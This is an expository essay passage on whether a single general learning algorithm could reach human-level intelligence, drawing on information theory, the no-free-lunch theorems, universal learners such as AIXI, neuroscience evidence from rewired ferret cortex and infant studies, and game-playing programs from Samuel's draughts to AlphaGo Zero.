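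But the inequality applies only to outcomes that could have been different. The number 81 necessarily equals the square of the sum of its digits, so by Shannon's measure the search program in the previous section learned nothing when it found 81. By the same measure, a mathematician who proves a theorem after twenty years of work has learned nothing either. By Kolmogorov's measure, too, a list of theorems contains hardly more information than the axioms and the instructions for deriving it. Neither measure captures what anyone gains by working out consequences, a gain Turing accused his critics of overlooking.

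### Information for an observer with limited time

Finzi and colleagues trace the trouble to a hidden assumption, that whoever receives the information has unlimited time to compute. One of their puzzles is AlphaZero, a short program that reached superhuman chess from little more than the rules and whose megabytes of learned parameters hold almost no information by the older measures. They propose a measure called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", for an observer who can compute for only a limited time T. Among all programs P that run within that time and assign probabilities to the data X, they look for the one that minimises

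|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the program, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program's predictions. For the best program, the length is the epiplexity, which measures the structure that the observer can learn, and the second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to the observer. The string 010101… scores low on both. Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign each bit a probability of one half and there is nothing more to learn.

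By this measure, computation can create information. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed of, say, 256 bits into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. In Shannon's theory, the long string still has at most 256 bits of information. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to fast programs, the string's entropy is close to its full length, while its epiplexity stays close to a small constant. Their proof assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers also assume but nobody has proved. But such a generator creates only apparent randomness, not the structure a learning machine needs.

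To look for structure, the researchers used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1. Each cell's next value depends on its present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, so eight bits specify a rule and there are 256 rules. The researchers ran three of the rules for 48 steps on random rows of 64 cells and trained neural networks of the kind used in language models to predict the final row from the first. Under rule 15, the networks soon predicted perfectly because there was little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress because they could not distinguish the result from random noise. Under rule 54, their predictions kept improving as training continued, and the measured epiplexity was high. The three programs were equally short and ran for equally long, but they differed in how much the networks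 could learn from their output.

Another experiment bears more directly on what people "put in". The researchers' program made a random table of how likely each of eight symbols was to follow each of the others, hid part of the table, and printed 512 symbols according to it. To predict the symbols well, a model has to use the visible part of the table and estimate the hidden part from the symbols so far. The trained networks reached the accuracy that requires both skills. They had therefore learned a method of inference that the program never used, since it had the whole table and didn't need to estimate anything. The researchers compare this to a murder mystery, whose author can choose the culprit first, while a reader has to work out who it is from the clues.

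An objector can correctly answer that, by Kolmogorov's measure, the structure was there all along, and Finzi and colleagues do not dispute this. But it was there only in the weak sense in which 81 was already in the search program.

The new measure, epiplexity, also has weaknesses. Finzi and colleagues can prove the existence of only a small amount of structure, which grows with the logarithm of the data's length, and the large amounts all come from experiments. The simpler of their two methods for estimating epiplexity from a training run typically gives figures several times higher than the more rigorous one. They also warn that a model may learn a lot of structure that is useless for the intended task. Still, in a test with chess records, the arrangement of the data that scored higher on epiplexity also produced models that were better at judging which player had the advantage.

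Researchers have already tried to use the measure to make a machine produce its own training data. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), a generator writes data for a separate learner and is rewarded according to how much each new batch improves the learner's predictions on the data generated so far. Data that are too easy or pure noise bring little improvement and therefore little reward. The data-processing inequality still holds, so the pair can discover consequences of the information it already has, but not facts about the world that neither program has encountered.

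### No free lunch

As with the one-parameter program, the same examples can fit several rules that disagree about new cases. In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert proved a family of results, now called the no-free-lunch theorems, about how well learners do when every possible rule counts equally. In a small example, three inputs, A, B and C, are each labeled "yes" or "no", so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. One learner always guesses B's label, and another always guesses the opposite.

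| True labels of A, B, C | Learner that repeats B's label | Learner that reverses B's label |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | right | wrong |
| yes, yes, no | wrong | right |
| yes, no, yes | wrong | right |
| yes, no, no | right | wrong |
| no, yes, yes | right | wrong |
| no, yes, no | wrong | right |
| no, no, yes | wrong | right |
| no, no, no | right | wrong |

Each learner is right about C under four of the eight rules. No learner can do better, because whatever labels A and B have, exactly two rules remain, one with "yes" for C and one with "no", so any guess is right under only one of them. Wolpert's theorem extends this to any number of inputs. Averaged over all possible rules, every learning algorithm has the same error on cases it has not seen, and with two labels that error is one half.

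The average depends on giving every rule the same weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, argue that equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the next label is still fifty-fifty after any number of examples. They defend a weaker claim that needs no averaging, which is that any algorithm that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. For example, if the true labels are yes, yes, no, the learner that repeats B's label fails and the learner that reverses it succeeds. So no learner of this kind is universal, and every learner needs an inductive bias. Hall reports that some critics go further and conclude that fast learning requires a bias so strong that any usable learner must be limited in scope.

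In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020), Wolpert says he uses the equal weighting to compare algorithms and never meant it as a description of the world. How well an algorithm does depends on how closely its bias matches the problems it meets. Wolpert argues that showing real problems are unevenly distributed is not enough to justify an algorithm, because the unevenness could favour a bad one. His example is a scientist who tests several methods on held-out data and picks the one that did worst. Averaged over all possible rules, this scientist does as well as a colleague who picks the best. Wolpert observes that everybody prefers the colleague's approach, but this preference rests on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down.

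### From no free lunch to no master algorithm

Some critics have used these theorems to argue against a general learning machine. In *The Search for the Universal Algorithm Continues*, published by Mind Matters, the software developer Jonathan Bartlett compares the search for a universal algorithm to the search for a perpetual motion machine. He argues that every algorithm relies on some expert knowledge, and that a machine can produce more theorems but never a new axiom.

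In *Artificial Intelligence's Homunculus Problem*, the mathematician William Dembski describes every success of AI as a search in a well-defined space, such as the space of chess moves. He argues that a library of such searches would not be intelligent, because something would still have to choose the right one for each situation. AI would therefore need a "search for a search", a master algorithm that he likens to a homunculus, a little person inside the machine who does the real thinking. He cites the no-free-lunch theorems and his own results on the "conservation of information" as further evidence that this higher search has no general solution. He calls human intelligence, by contrast, a general faculty that can match abilities to problems as they arise. Dembski says he is not offering a strict proof of impossibility.

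The theorems do not support the contrast he draws. The three-input example applies to people as well as machines. A person who sees only the labels of A and B will also be right about C under four of the eight rules, whether or not that person has an immaterial soul. If the no-free-lunch theorems ruled out general intelligence, they would rule it out in humans too. People do well because their expectations suit the world they live in, and the theorems do not prevent a machine from having such expectations.

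Nearly all strings are incompressible, so if every possible rule is equally likely to be chosen, the chosen rule will nearly always have no pattern. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) proves that on such data no model of limited size can do noticeably better than chance once the data set is large enough. Real data do have patterns. The researchers used trained networks to compress the labels of a range of real data sets and saved far more space than would be possible if the labels were random.

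The researchers then looked for a matching preference, or "simplicity bias", in the networks. They took tables of data on subjects such as flight delays and advertisement clicks, turned each row into a small image, and trained networks designed for photographs on these images. The networks predicted well, although neighbouring pixels were unrelated. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences as the shortest formula for them grew longer. It could have learned this bias from human writing, so the researchers also tested untrained networks with random parameters. These also produced simple sequences far more often than chance would. "Simple" here mostly meant that a short pattern repeats, which is only a small part of what makes the world predictable.

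Goldblum and colleagues also have a reply to the "search for a search", though they do not mention Dembski. Suppose a machine tries out 100 million different models on 20,000 held-back examples and keeps the best. They calculate, with a probability above 99%, that its score will differ from its accuracy on new cases of the same kind by less than 3.4 percentage points. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so squaring the number of candidates at most doubles the number needed. Choosing among methods is therefore an ordinary learning problem that doesn't require a homunculus. It takes fairly little data, although trying 100 million models would take a great deal of computing.

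As Wolpert would point out, all this assumes a particular spread of problems, and nobody has derived from pure logic that the world favours simple rules. But the objector relies on the same regularity when crediting people with intelligence, and an argument about what machines can do in this world may use facts about this world. A related theorem about optimisation, the search for the input with the best score, shows how special the contrary assumption is. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, explain that when all problems in a set are equally likely, all methods perform equally well if and only if shuffling the scores of any problem in the set always gives another problem in the set. Very few sets have this property. A set of landscapes, for example, lacks it, because shuffling the heights on a map of the Alps does not produce another landscape.

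Goldblum and colleagues cite the spread of a single design, the transformer, from language to images and tables as a sign that one learner can serve many fields. This counts against the view that every kind of task needs its own algorithm. They also acknowledge that a transformer does a fixed amount of computing for each input, so there are many short programs, especially ones with long loops, that it cannot carry out in a single pass. A learner that prefers simple rules may therefore be unable to use some of them. Because people designed the transformer, its success does not show that a machine could have found a suitable bias without them.

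### Universal learners and their price

Mathematicians have also proved that very general learners exist, at least in theory. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described one in 1964. To predict the next bit of a sequence, his method considers every program that might be producing the sequence. A program ℓ bits long gets the weight 2⁻ˡ, so each additional bit halves its weight. The method drops every program whose output conflicts with the bits so far, then adds up the weights of the remaining programs that output 0 next and those that output 1, and predicts the bit with the larger total.

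If some program produces the sequence, the method makes at most K mistakes, where K is the length in bits of the shortest such program. The weights add up to at most 1 at the start, provided that no program is the beginning of another. Whenever the prediction is wrong, at least half of the voting weight was on the wrong bit, and the method drops that weight. After m mistakes, at most 2⁻ᵐ is left. The shortest program that produces the sequence is always right and keeps its weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so m can't be more than K. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the method makes at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the sequence goes on for ever. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2003) concludes that sequence prediction has a "universally optimal solution".

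No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method, because it would have to know which of the programs will ever print another bit, and Turing showed that no program can work this out in every case. A cleverer design could not avoid the problem, because every learner that a computer can run will fail on some sequence with a short description. If a predictor is a program, somebody can write a slightly longer program that runs it and always prints the opposite of what it predicts, so the predictor is wrong at every step. Hall points out that Solomonoff's method can be complete only because it is incomputable.

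The method also depends on the programming language. Switching to another language changes K by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two, which stops mattering over a long enough sequence but can determine the prediction over a short one. For example, a language can be designed so that some absurd sequence has a one-bit program, and a predictor that uses this language will initially give that sequence a high probability. Even the universal learner therefore has an inductive bias, which somebody has to choose by choosing the language.

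Hutter extended Solomonoff's method from predicting to acting. In each cycle, his agent, AIXI, takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It chooses its actions to maximise the total reward it expects over its lifetime. If AIXI knew how its environment worked, choosing them would be a standard problem in decision theory. Since it does not, it uses Solomonoff's method to weigh all the programs that might be running the environment. It assumes only that the environment follows some computable law, which may involve chance. Hutter gives what he calls strong arguments that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. He also remarks that the agent can become more intelligent than the environment it learns from, contrary to the idea that a pupil can never get more from its teachers than they have.

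AIXI, like Solomonoff's method, is incomputable, and its limit on errors is weaker because it must act as well as predict. An early account of the theory, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, proves only that the number of errors stays below roughly 2ᴷ instead of K, because each mistake may rule out only one program instead of half the weight. For K = 1,000, the limit is a 302-digit number instead of 1,000. The paper says that much better bounds may exist but gives only weak arguments for them. The choice of programming language also matters more for a system that acts. If the shortest programs in that language describe a world where a particular step ends all reward, the agent may never take that step and so never learn that it is safe.

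Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run in principle, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. Each cycle takes on the order of t × 2ˡ steps. If l is 100 bits, about twelve typed characters, 2ˡ is roughly 10³⁰. A machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years for one cycle, even if every program ran for only one step.

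The computer scientist Leonid Levin had used a similar idea in the 1970s for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Levin search runs all programs side by side and gives each program of length ℓ bits a 2⁻ˡ share of the time. If a program of that length solves the problem in t steps, the search finds the solution in roughly 2ˡ × t steps, plus the time for checking. Theorists call the search optimal "up to a constant" because the factor 2ˡ does not grow with the size of the problem. This constant is about a million for a 20-bit solver, but for a solver as long as an ordinary computer program it is so large that no machine anyone could build would finish the search. Which solvers are short again depends on the choice of programming language.

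In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a system meant to remove such constants by rewriting itself. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a formal statement of its goal, and axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and whatever its makers know about its environment. Alongside its other work, it uses an extended form of Levin search to look for a new version of its code and a proof that switching to it now will serve the goal better than keeping the present code. When it finds such a proof, it switches, and the new code may replace every part of the old, including the proof searcher. Because the proof must also show that switching now is better than continuing to search for other versions, Schmidhuber can show that each switch is globally optimal, rather than only a local improvement, given the axioms.

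A Gödel machine rewrites its own program only when it can prove that the change would help. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine will never be able to make some useful rewrites. A real machine will also miss those whose proofs are too long for it to find. Schmidhuber replies that if there is no proof that a change would help, "then humans cannot do much either". This is hard to accept, because engineers routinely improve programs by trying a change and measuring the result, and almost never prove that it will help. The machine also needs people to write its axioms and state its goal, and the running time of its initial proof search still includes the enormous constants of Levin's method.

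### What the theorems leave open

No computer program can literally be the master algorithm Domingos imagined, one that learns everything learnable, because another program can always compute its predictions and do the opposite. But human-level intelligence requires less. People cannot predict every sequence that a short program could print, and nobody considers them less intelligent for failing to predict rule 30. A machine with the same blind spots as people, or different ones that matter as little, would still have human-level intelligence.

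Some learners need too much computation to run, and others are too narrow to be of much use. There may be a program between these extremes that people could write and run, with a bias that suits our world well enough. These theorems do not settle whether such a program exists, because they contain constants that nobody can calculate for a human mind and depend on how problems are distributed in the real world, which can only be learned by observation. The theorems require facts to come from data and the bias to come from somewhere, but they do not show that people must supply either. A camera can provide data, and an automatic search can provide part of a bias. Evolution supplied the bias in humans, the only learners everyone agrees have reached human level, and how much of that bias is specialized for particular tasks is a question for biology.

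## Evidence from brains: one learning procedure or many

The human brain grows from a single fertilised cell. Most of what that cell passes on is in its DNA, whose length biologists know. Turing's hope of writing a simple child machine looks reasonable if this inherited specification is short and most of the brain learns by one procedure. But if the brain depends on hundreds of inherited mechanisms that each do a different job, a programmer might have to write something equivalent to all of them.

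### How much the genome can specify

In LibreTexts' *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, Michael Nielsen, who wrote a textbook on neural networks, estimates how much genetic information separates human brains from chimpanzee brains. He compares these species because he guesses that the most interesting principles of human thought lie in the differences between them. Their genomes differ at roughly 125 million of their 3 billion base pairs, the units of DNA. Each position holds one of four letters, which takes two bits to record, so the differences amount to 250 million bits. Nobody knows how much of this concerns the brain, but Nielsen assumes half, or 125 million bits. English text carries about one bit per letter, so this is equivalent to some 25 million words, about thirty times the length of the King James Bible.

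He then compares this with the brain's wiring. A brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections between them. Describing each connection with ten numbers would take around 70 quadrillion bits, half a billion times the genetic figure. Nielsen concludes that the genome cannot contain a list of connections and must specify only a broad architecture and some basic principles.

Almost every step in this estimate could be wrong by a large factor. In 2025, geneticists who had sequenced complete ape genomes reported that at least an eighth of an ape's genome does not line up one-to-one with another species'. That would triple the count of 125 million, although much of the extra DNA is repetitive and would take few bits to describe. Nielsen also leaves out the bits needed to record where each difference goes. On the other hand, most of the differences probably arose by chance and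 do nothing, so the share that matters for the brain could be far below half. But chimpanzees are clever too, and if human intelligence depends mainly on what the two species have in common, as Nielsen admits it might, the estimate leaves out most of the specification.

His main conclusion holds despite all of these errors. The human genome contains at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Even at one bit per connection, specifying the brain's wiring would take 100 trillion bits, about 17,000 times as many. The rest of the information has to come from experience and from chance events as the brain grows.

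But a specification that is short compared with the brain can still be long for a programmer to write. At forty characters a line and eight bits a character, 125 million bits is about 390,000 lines of code. Nielsen doubts that anyone will ever find a program of under a thousand lines that produces intelligence, though he thinks researchers should work as if one existed. The genome's length also leaves out the chemistry of the living cell needed to use it, just as a program's length leaves out the computer that runs it.

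### The case for a common cortical procedure

The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, and people use it for seeing, planning and speaking. In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that it consists of one small circuit repeated many times. On this view, an area deals with sight or touch because of what it connects to. Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* quotes him as writing that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex." He distinguished his proposal from Karl Lashley's older idea of equipotentiality, that one part of the cortex can do the work of another. He also expected the repeated circuits to differ between the cortex and other major parts of the brain.

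In his 2004 book *On Intelligence*, Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who turned to brain theory, called Mountcastle's article the Rosetta stone of neuroscience. He took it to mean that every region of the cortex runs the same algorithm. In Hawkins's account, each region learns which inputs tend to follow one another and predicts the next one. When it recognises a sequence, it sends a short label to the region above, and when a prediction fails, it sends up more detail. Information Philosopher objects that Mountcastle claimed only that the columns of cells process their inputs in a similar way. The objection is fair, because similar circuits can run different algorithms. Hawkins was also vague about how a region comes to treat different views of one object as the same thing, a central step in the theory.

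The most famous support for the idea of a common learning procedure comes from experiments on ferrets. Ferrets are born with very immature brains, so surgeons can redirect nerve fibres before they settle. Signals from the ears normally reach the auditory cortex through a relay in the thalamus, deep in the brain. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) describe operating on ferrets one day after birth. They cut this relay off from the ears and removed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure where many fibres from the eyes normally end. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory relay. The surgeons had left the relay's connections to the cortex intact, so visual signals reached the auditory cortex through its usual wiring.

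When the ferrets had grown up, the researchers showed them stripes at various angles and filmed the changes in reflected light that accompany activity in the cortex. In a normal visual cortex, cells that prefer the same angle lie together, and the preferred angle changes in an orderly way around points called pinwheel centres. The rewired auditory cortex also had such a map. The researchers recorded from 42 single cells there and found them as sharply tuned to angle as cells in normal visual cortex. In two ordinary ferrets, the stripes produced no measurable response in the auditory cortex.

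The new map was cruder than the one in normal visual cortex, with 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre instead of 4.5, and larger, less regular patches. The long-range connections within the cortex had also changed, but only partly towards the visual pattern. Sharma and colleagues injected a tracer that marks the cells connected to one spot, and found about twelve clusters of these cells in both rewired and visual cortex, compared with four in ordinary auditory cortex. The clusters in rewired cortex were intermediate in size between those in visual and ordinary auditory cortex.

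An earlier result from the same laboratory is harder to explain as a slight adjustment of existing wiring. Auditory cortex normally maps the cochlea, which sorts sounds by frequency along a single dimension. Roe, Pallas and colleagues reported in *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* that the auditory cortex of rewired ferrets instead held a two-dimensional map of the retina.

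A companion experiment in 2000 tested whether ferrets could use this cortex to see. The experimenters rewired only one side of the brain and trained the animals to respond in one way to lights and in another to sounds. When a light appeared where only the rewired side could detect it, the ferrets responded as they did to other lights. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reproduces results from one ferret that confirm the rewired auditory cortex was responsible. Destroying that cortex badly impaired the ferret's detection of light but not of sound, while destroying what was left of the ordinary visual pathway made no significant difference.

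The ferrets' vision was poor, however. They could distinguish coarse stripes from finer ones, but they saw less detail than normal ferrets. Nielsen points out that the tests covered only the most basic aspects of sight, and he considers them limited evidence for common principles.

### What the rewired cortex inherited

Mriganka Sur, who led the ferret research, called the result "dramatic evidence" of the developing brain's ability to adapt (MIT News, *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn*). In a later, more guarded review in *Cortical Development*, Sur (2015) writes that visual input changed the connections in auditory cortex within limits that the auditory cortex itself seemed to set.

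Sur describes transplants in rats that support the same conclusion. When surgeons move a piece of very young visual cortex into the region for touch, it connects to the touch pathway and forms "barrels", the clusters of cells that normally correspond to single whiskers. This happens only if the piece is taken before about the sixteenth day after conception. Pieces taken later extend connections towards the visual pathway instead. Several genes are also active in some areas of the cortex and not others before any fibres arrive from the thalamus. Genes therefore set the rough layout of the cortex, and incoming signals add the detail and can partly change the layout for a short time.

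Makin and Krakauer reject even this much flexibility. They argue that no area of the cortex can take on an unrelated function, and that damage or unusual input only strengthens abilities the area already had. In one of their examples, a stroke destroyed the patch of a mouse's cortex that dealt with a particular whisker. Researchers then plucked the other whiskers to force the mouse to rely on that one. Neighbouring cells that already responded to the whisker responded more strongly, but no new cells began responding to it. A University of Cambridge summary of their review adds the example of cats born deaf, whose auditory cortex seems to have switched to vision but begins processing sound as soon as the cats receive a cochlear implant.

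This is a good argument against the popular picture of a brain that rewires itself for any purpose, but a much weaker one against the idea of a common procedure. If every area ran the same procedure from the start, no area would need to change what it computes to handle a new kind of input. Makin and Krakauer themselves explain some apparent takeovers by a general capacity that works on any input. The ferret evidence has a more serious limit, because the surgeons replaced one sense with another. Sight and hearing could share a procedure that is useless for grammar or for planning a journey.

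### The case for many mechanisms

Minsky's doubts about any single mechanism, which dated from his 1961 work on search, grew into a theory of the whole mind. In *The Society of Mind*, he described intelligence as the work of many simple processes, which he called agents. To build a tower of blocks, for example, a child needs an agent that starts the tower, one that adds blocks and one that determines when to stop. The agent that adds blocks uses others to find a block, pick it up and put it in place. None of them knows what a tower is. Minsky thought the power of intelligence came from "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle."

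He later supported this with anatomy, pointing out that the brain has hundreds of regions with different architectures, many of them involved in different mental activities. Other writers add that people everywhere share specialised behaviours, such as music, swear words and a taboo on incest between mother and son. Nielsen replies that all this variety might come from a few shared principles, just as gravity explains the motions of both comets and planets. That is possible, but it is only an analogy until someone states the principles.

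The anatomical evidence for several learning procedures is strongest outside the cortex. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, contains most of the brain's neurons. Its circuit is quite different from the cortex's, and it seems to learn from signals about errors in movement. The basal ganglia learn from reward, and the hippocampus quickly stores memories of single events. So even if Mountcastle and Hawkins were right about the cortex, the brain as a whole would use several learning procedures. It is less clear how many of them intelligence requires. Doctors have found a few people born with almost no cerebellum. They are clumsy and often have some mental impairment, but they can talk and reason.

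The differences within the cortex are smaller. Sur notes that the primary visual area of primates has twice the density of neurons found in other areas. A 2023 survey of gene activity in eight areas of the human cortex found the same two dozen broad classes of cell in every area, though their proportions varied and the visual area differed most. Both sides can cite this result, because nobody knows how large a difference in cells it takes to change what a circuit computes.

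In 2014 Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean argued in *Science* that researchers had spent almost four decades looking for a single cortical circuit without agreeing that one exists. They suggested that the cortex has a set of different elementary operations, and that each area combines them in its own way, much as programs combine a processor's instructions. They also observed that artificial networks with a uniform design could recognise images and speech but had made little progress with language and reasoning. This last point is now out of date, because transformers repeat one layer design many times and handle language well. Their success removes one reason for thinking that the cortex can't be uniform, though it doesn't show that it is.

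It is still unclear from newer maps of the brain whether it uses one learning procedure or many. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a reconstruction of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. Researchers can look for a repeating circuit in it, but it covers only visual areas, and they would need similar maps of distant areas for comparison. That September, the International Brain Laboratory reported recordings from more than 600,000 neurons in mice making simple choices. Signals related to the mouse's actions and rewards appeared almost everywhere in the brain. This is evidence against modules that work in isolation, but areas that share signals may still learn in different ways.

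### What infants know

If babies know things they could not have learned, their brains must start with more than a general learning procedure. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman tested what five-month-old babies know about hidden objects. The babies first watched a screen swing back and forth like a drawbridge until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box in its path. On some trials the screen stopped when it reached the box, and on others a hidden mechanism lowered the box so that the screen appeared to pass through it. The babies looked longer at the impossible event, and the researchers concluded that the babies knew the box still existed when it was out of sight and that solid things cannot pass through each other. Spelke later argued that people inherit systems of "core knowledge" about objects, agents, numbers and places.

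Critics answered that the babies may simply have preferred the full swing they were already used to. The babies might also have had enough time to learn that objects are solid, since a five-month-old who is awake ten hours a day has been looking at the world for about 1,500 hours.

Newborns give cleaner evidence. Within an hour or so of birth, babies turn their heads further to follow a pattern of blobs arranged like a face than to follow the same blobs scrambled. Researchers can control an animal's experience completely. Chicks hatched in darkness preferred dots that moved like a walking hen to dots that moved at random. They had never seen anything move, so they could not have learned this preference from what they had seen. But a preference for faces or hens is much simpler than knowledge of physics. It makes a young animal look at the right things, which it can then learn about.

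### A learner with an inherited guide

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has built a theory around this division of labour in a series of essays he began in 2022. He divides the brain into two parts. One learns "from scratch" and includes the cortex, cerebellum and striatum, which together make up well over 90% of the brain's volume. The other, which he calls the steering subsystem, consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains many inherited circuits for things like hunger, pain, flinching and an interest in faces, and it sends the learning part signals about what is going well or badly.

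Byrnes uses "from scratch" to mean that the learning part's outputs are useless to the animal at first and become useful only through learning. The learning part is not a blank slate, because genes determine its learning rules and large-scale wiring, just as the programmer in the one-parameter example chose the update rule and the form of the prediction. His theory explains how newborns can have preferences without much knowledge, and it allows for both a fairly uniform cortex and a messy collection of inherited drives.

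In a 2025 essay, Byrnes argued that intelligence probably has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet, and that today's language models do not have it. His main evidence is that groups of people whose brains evolved for foraging invented farming, mathematics and spaceflight without outside teachers. He reasons that evolution cannot have prepared a special mechanism for each of these, so the part of the brain that learns must be very general.

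One of several objections is that parts of the cortex work before they have had any chance to learn from the world. For example, cells in a monkey's visual cortex are already tuned to angles at birth. Byrnes has a reasonable answer, which is that the developing brain produces its own signals. Sur describes waves of activity that sweep across the retina before the eyes open, and says that the cortex needs spontaneous activity to set up its first connections. An inherited program could therefore be generating the cortex's first training data. But in 2024 researchers raised zebrafish larvae on a drug that blocked their nerve activity, and working visual circuits formed anyway. Fish have no neocortex, so the experiment does not refute Byrnes, but it shows that genes can specify more of a circuit than his theory would suggest.

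Another objection is that many millions of people took thousands of years to invent mathematics, and each generation started from what the previous one had written down or taught, so the historical evidence may reflect culture as much as the core of intelligence. Byrnes can reply that chimpanzees have had just as long and that machines could also work in large groups. A third problem is that "fairly simple" has no agreed size. If the learning part takes a few million bits to specify, it is tiny next to the brain but could still take engineers a very long time to find.

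### What an existence proof leaves out

Many scientists assume that the brain works entirely by physical processes that a computer could simulate. If so, some program could in principle have human-level intelligence. The physicist Roger Penrose rejects the assumption because he believes that mathematical understanding depends on physics that no computer can reproduce.

Brains seem to use several learning algorithms, along with many inherited drives, which gives some support to the claim that one algorithm is not enough. But this matters less than it might seem for writing a child machine, because a single program can contain four learning rules and a hundred drives, and it could still be much shorter than the 390,000 lines that Nielsen's figure implies.

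Even a short specification can be very hard to find, as the running time of Levin search shows. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first brains to ours, testing each new variant by whether an animal lived or died. We also can't tell from our own existence whether human-level intelligence was likely to evolve. As Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012, even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who asks the question will live on a planet where it did. They saw the separate evolution of clever animals such as crows and octopuses as some evidence that the early stages are not so unlikely. But it isn't evidence about the last step, to human-level intelligence, which happened only once.

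Unlike evolution, engineers can aim at intelligence directly and copy a good design in seconds. Evolution favoured intelligence only when it helped animals to reproduce. But to repeat evolution's search on a computer, engineers would have to decide what counts as success and build the world in which the candidates compete, which no one had to do for evolution.

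## Experiments with one learning method and little human knowledge

Researchers can choose a learning method for a computer program, leave out as much human knowledge as they can, and measure how far the program gets. This is similar to rerunning evolution with less built in at the start, which nobody can do. Most of these researchers have used games, because games have fixed rules and clear results, and a computer can play millions of them.

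### Samuel's draughts program

In his 1959 paper on draughts, Samuel described two ways to build a learning machine. One was to train a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, which he thought should lead to general-purpose machines. The other was to write a highly organised program that would learn only certain specific things. He chose the organised program because the computers of the day could run it, although he would have to reprogram the machine for each new task.

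Samuel gave his program the rules, a method of looking a few moves ahead, and 38 terms for scoring a position. Each term compared the two sides in one respect, such as control of the centre. The program multiplied 16 of the terms by weights and added the results. It had to learn which 16 to use, how much weight to give each, and whether a high value was good or bad. Samuel fixed one further term himself, the advantage in pieces, because it defined the task. He noted that if he reversed its sign, the program would play to give its pieces away and would get better at this as it learned.

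The program learned by comparing its score for a position with the score it got by looking several moves ahead along the likely line of play. If the first score was 10 and the second was 14, the first was probably too low, so the terms that raised it should get more weight and the terms that lowered it should get less. The program kept a running record of how well each term agreed with these corrections, and set the weights from that record.

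For practice, the program played against itself as two opponents, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. After Alpha had lost three times, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, in case Alpha was stuck with weights that no small change could improve.

Alpha won 16 of the first 28 games and lost 12. Its learning was erratic, and at least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point. By the end it was playing like a "better-than-average player", though it still couldn't win a standard ending with two kings against one. Samuel then made four main changes to fix the faults he found, one of which stopped the program from learning so much from an opponent's bad moves. He also used the results of the earlier tests to choose the new starting terms. In the next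 28 games Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. Samuel warned that the two sets of figures were not strictly comparable, but the second program was clearly more stable, partly because of his repairs.

Samuel's draughts program learned to outplay him in only 8 or 10 hours of machine time, which refutes the idea that a machine can never play better than its programmer. But Samuel was not an expert at draughts, and he had found no satisfactory way for the program to generate its own terms for evaluating positions.

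Later writers claimed much more. In 1962 the program won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as one of the country's foremost players, and many people came to believe that computers had mastered draughts. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints a correction by Jonathan Schaeffer, who built a much stronger program called Chinook. Nealey had not yet won even his state championship, and he lost because of an elementary blunder. The program then also blundered, but Nealey missed the chance to draw. Nealey took the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world title and lost all eight. Schaeffer's team solved draughts in 2007 by proving that perfect play on both sides leads to a draw.

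### Learning Go and chess from random moves

The kind of network that Samuel had passed over became practical decades later. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol after learning from millions of moves by human experts. DeepMind then built AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. Silver reported in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* that it started from random play and beat the earlier program by 100 games to 0. According to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and overtook its predecessor after 36 hours.

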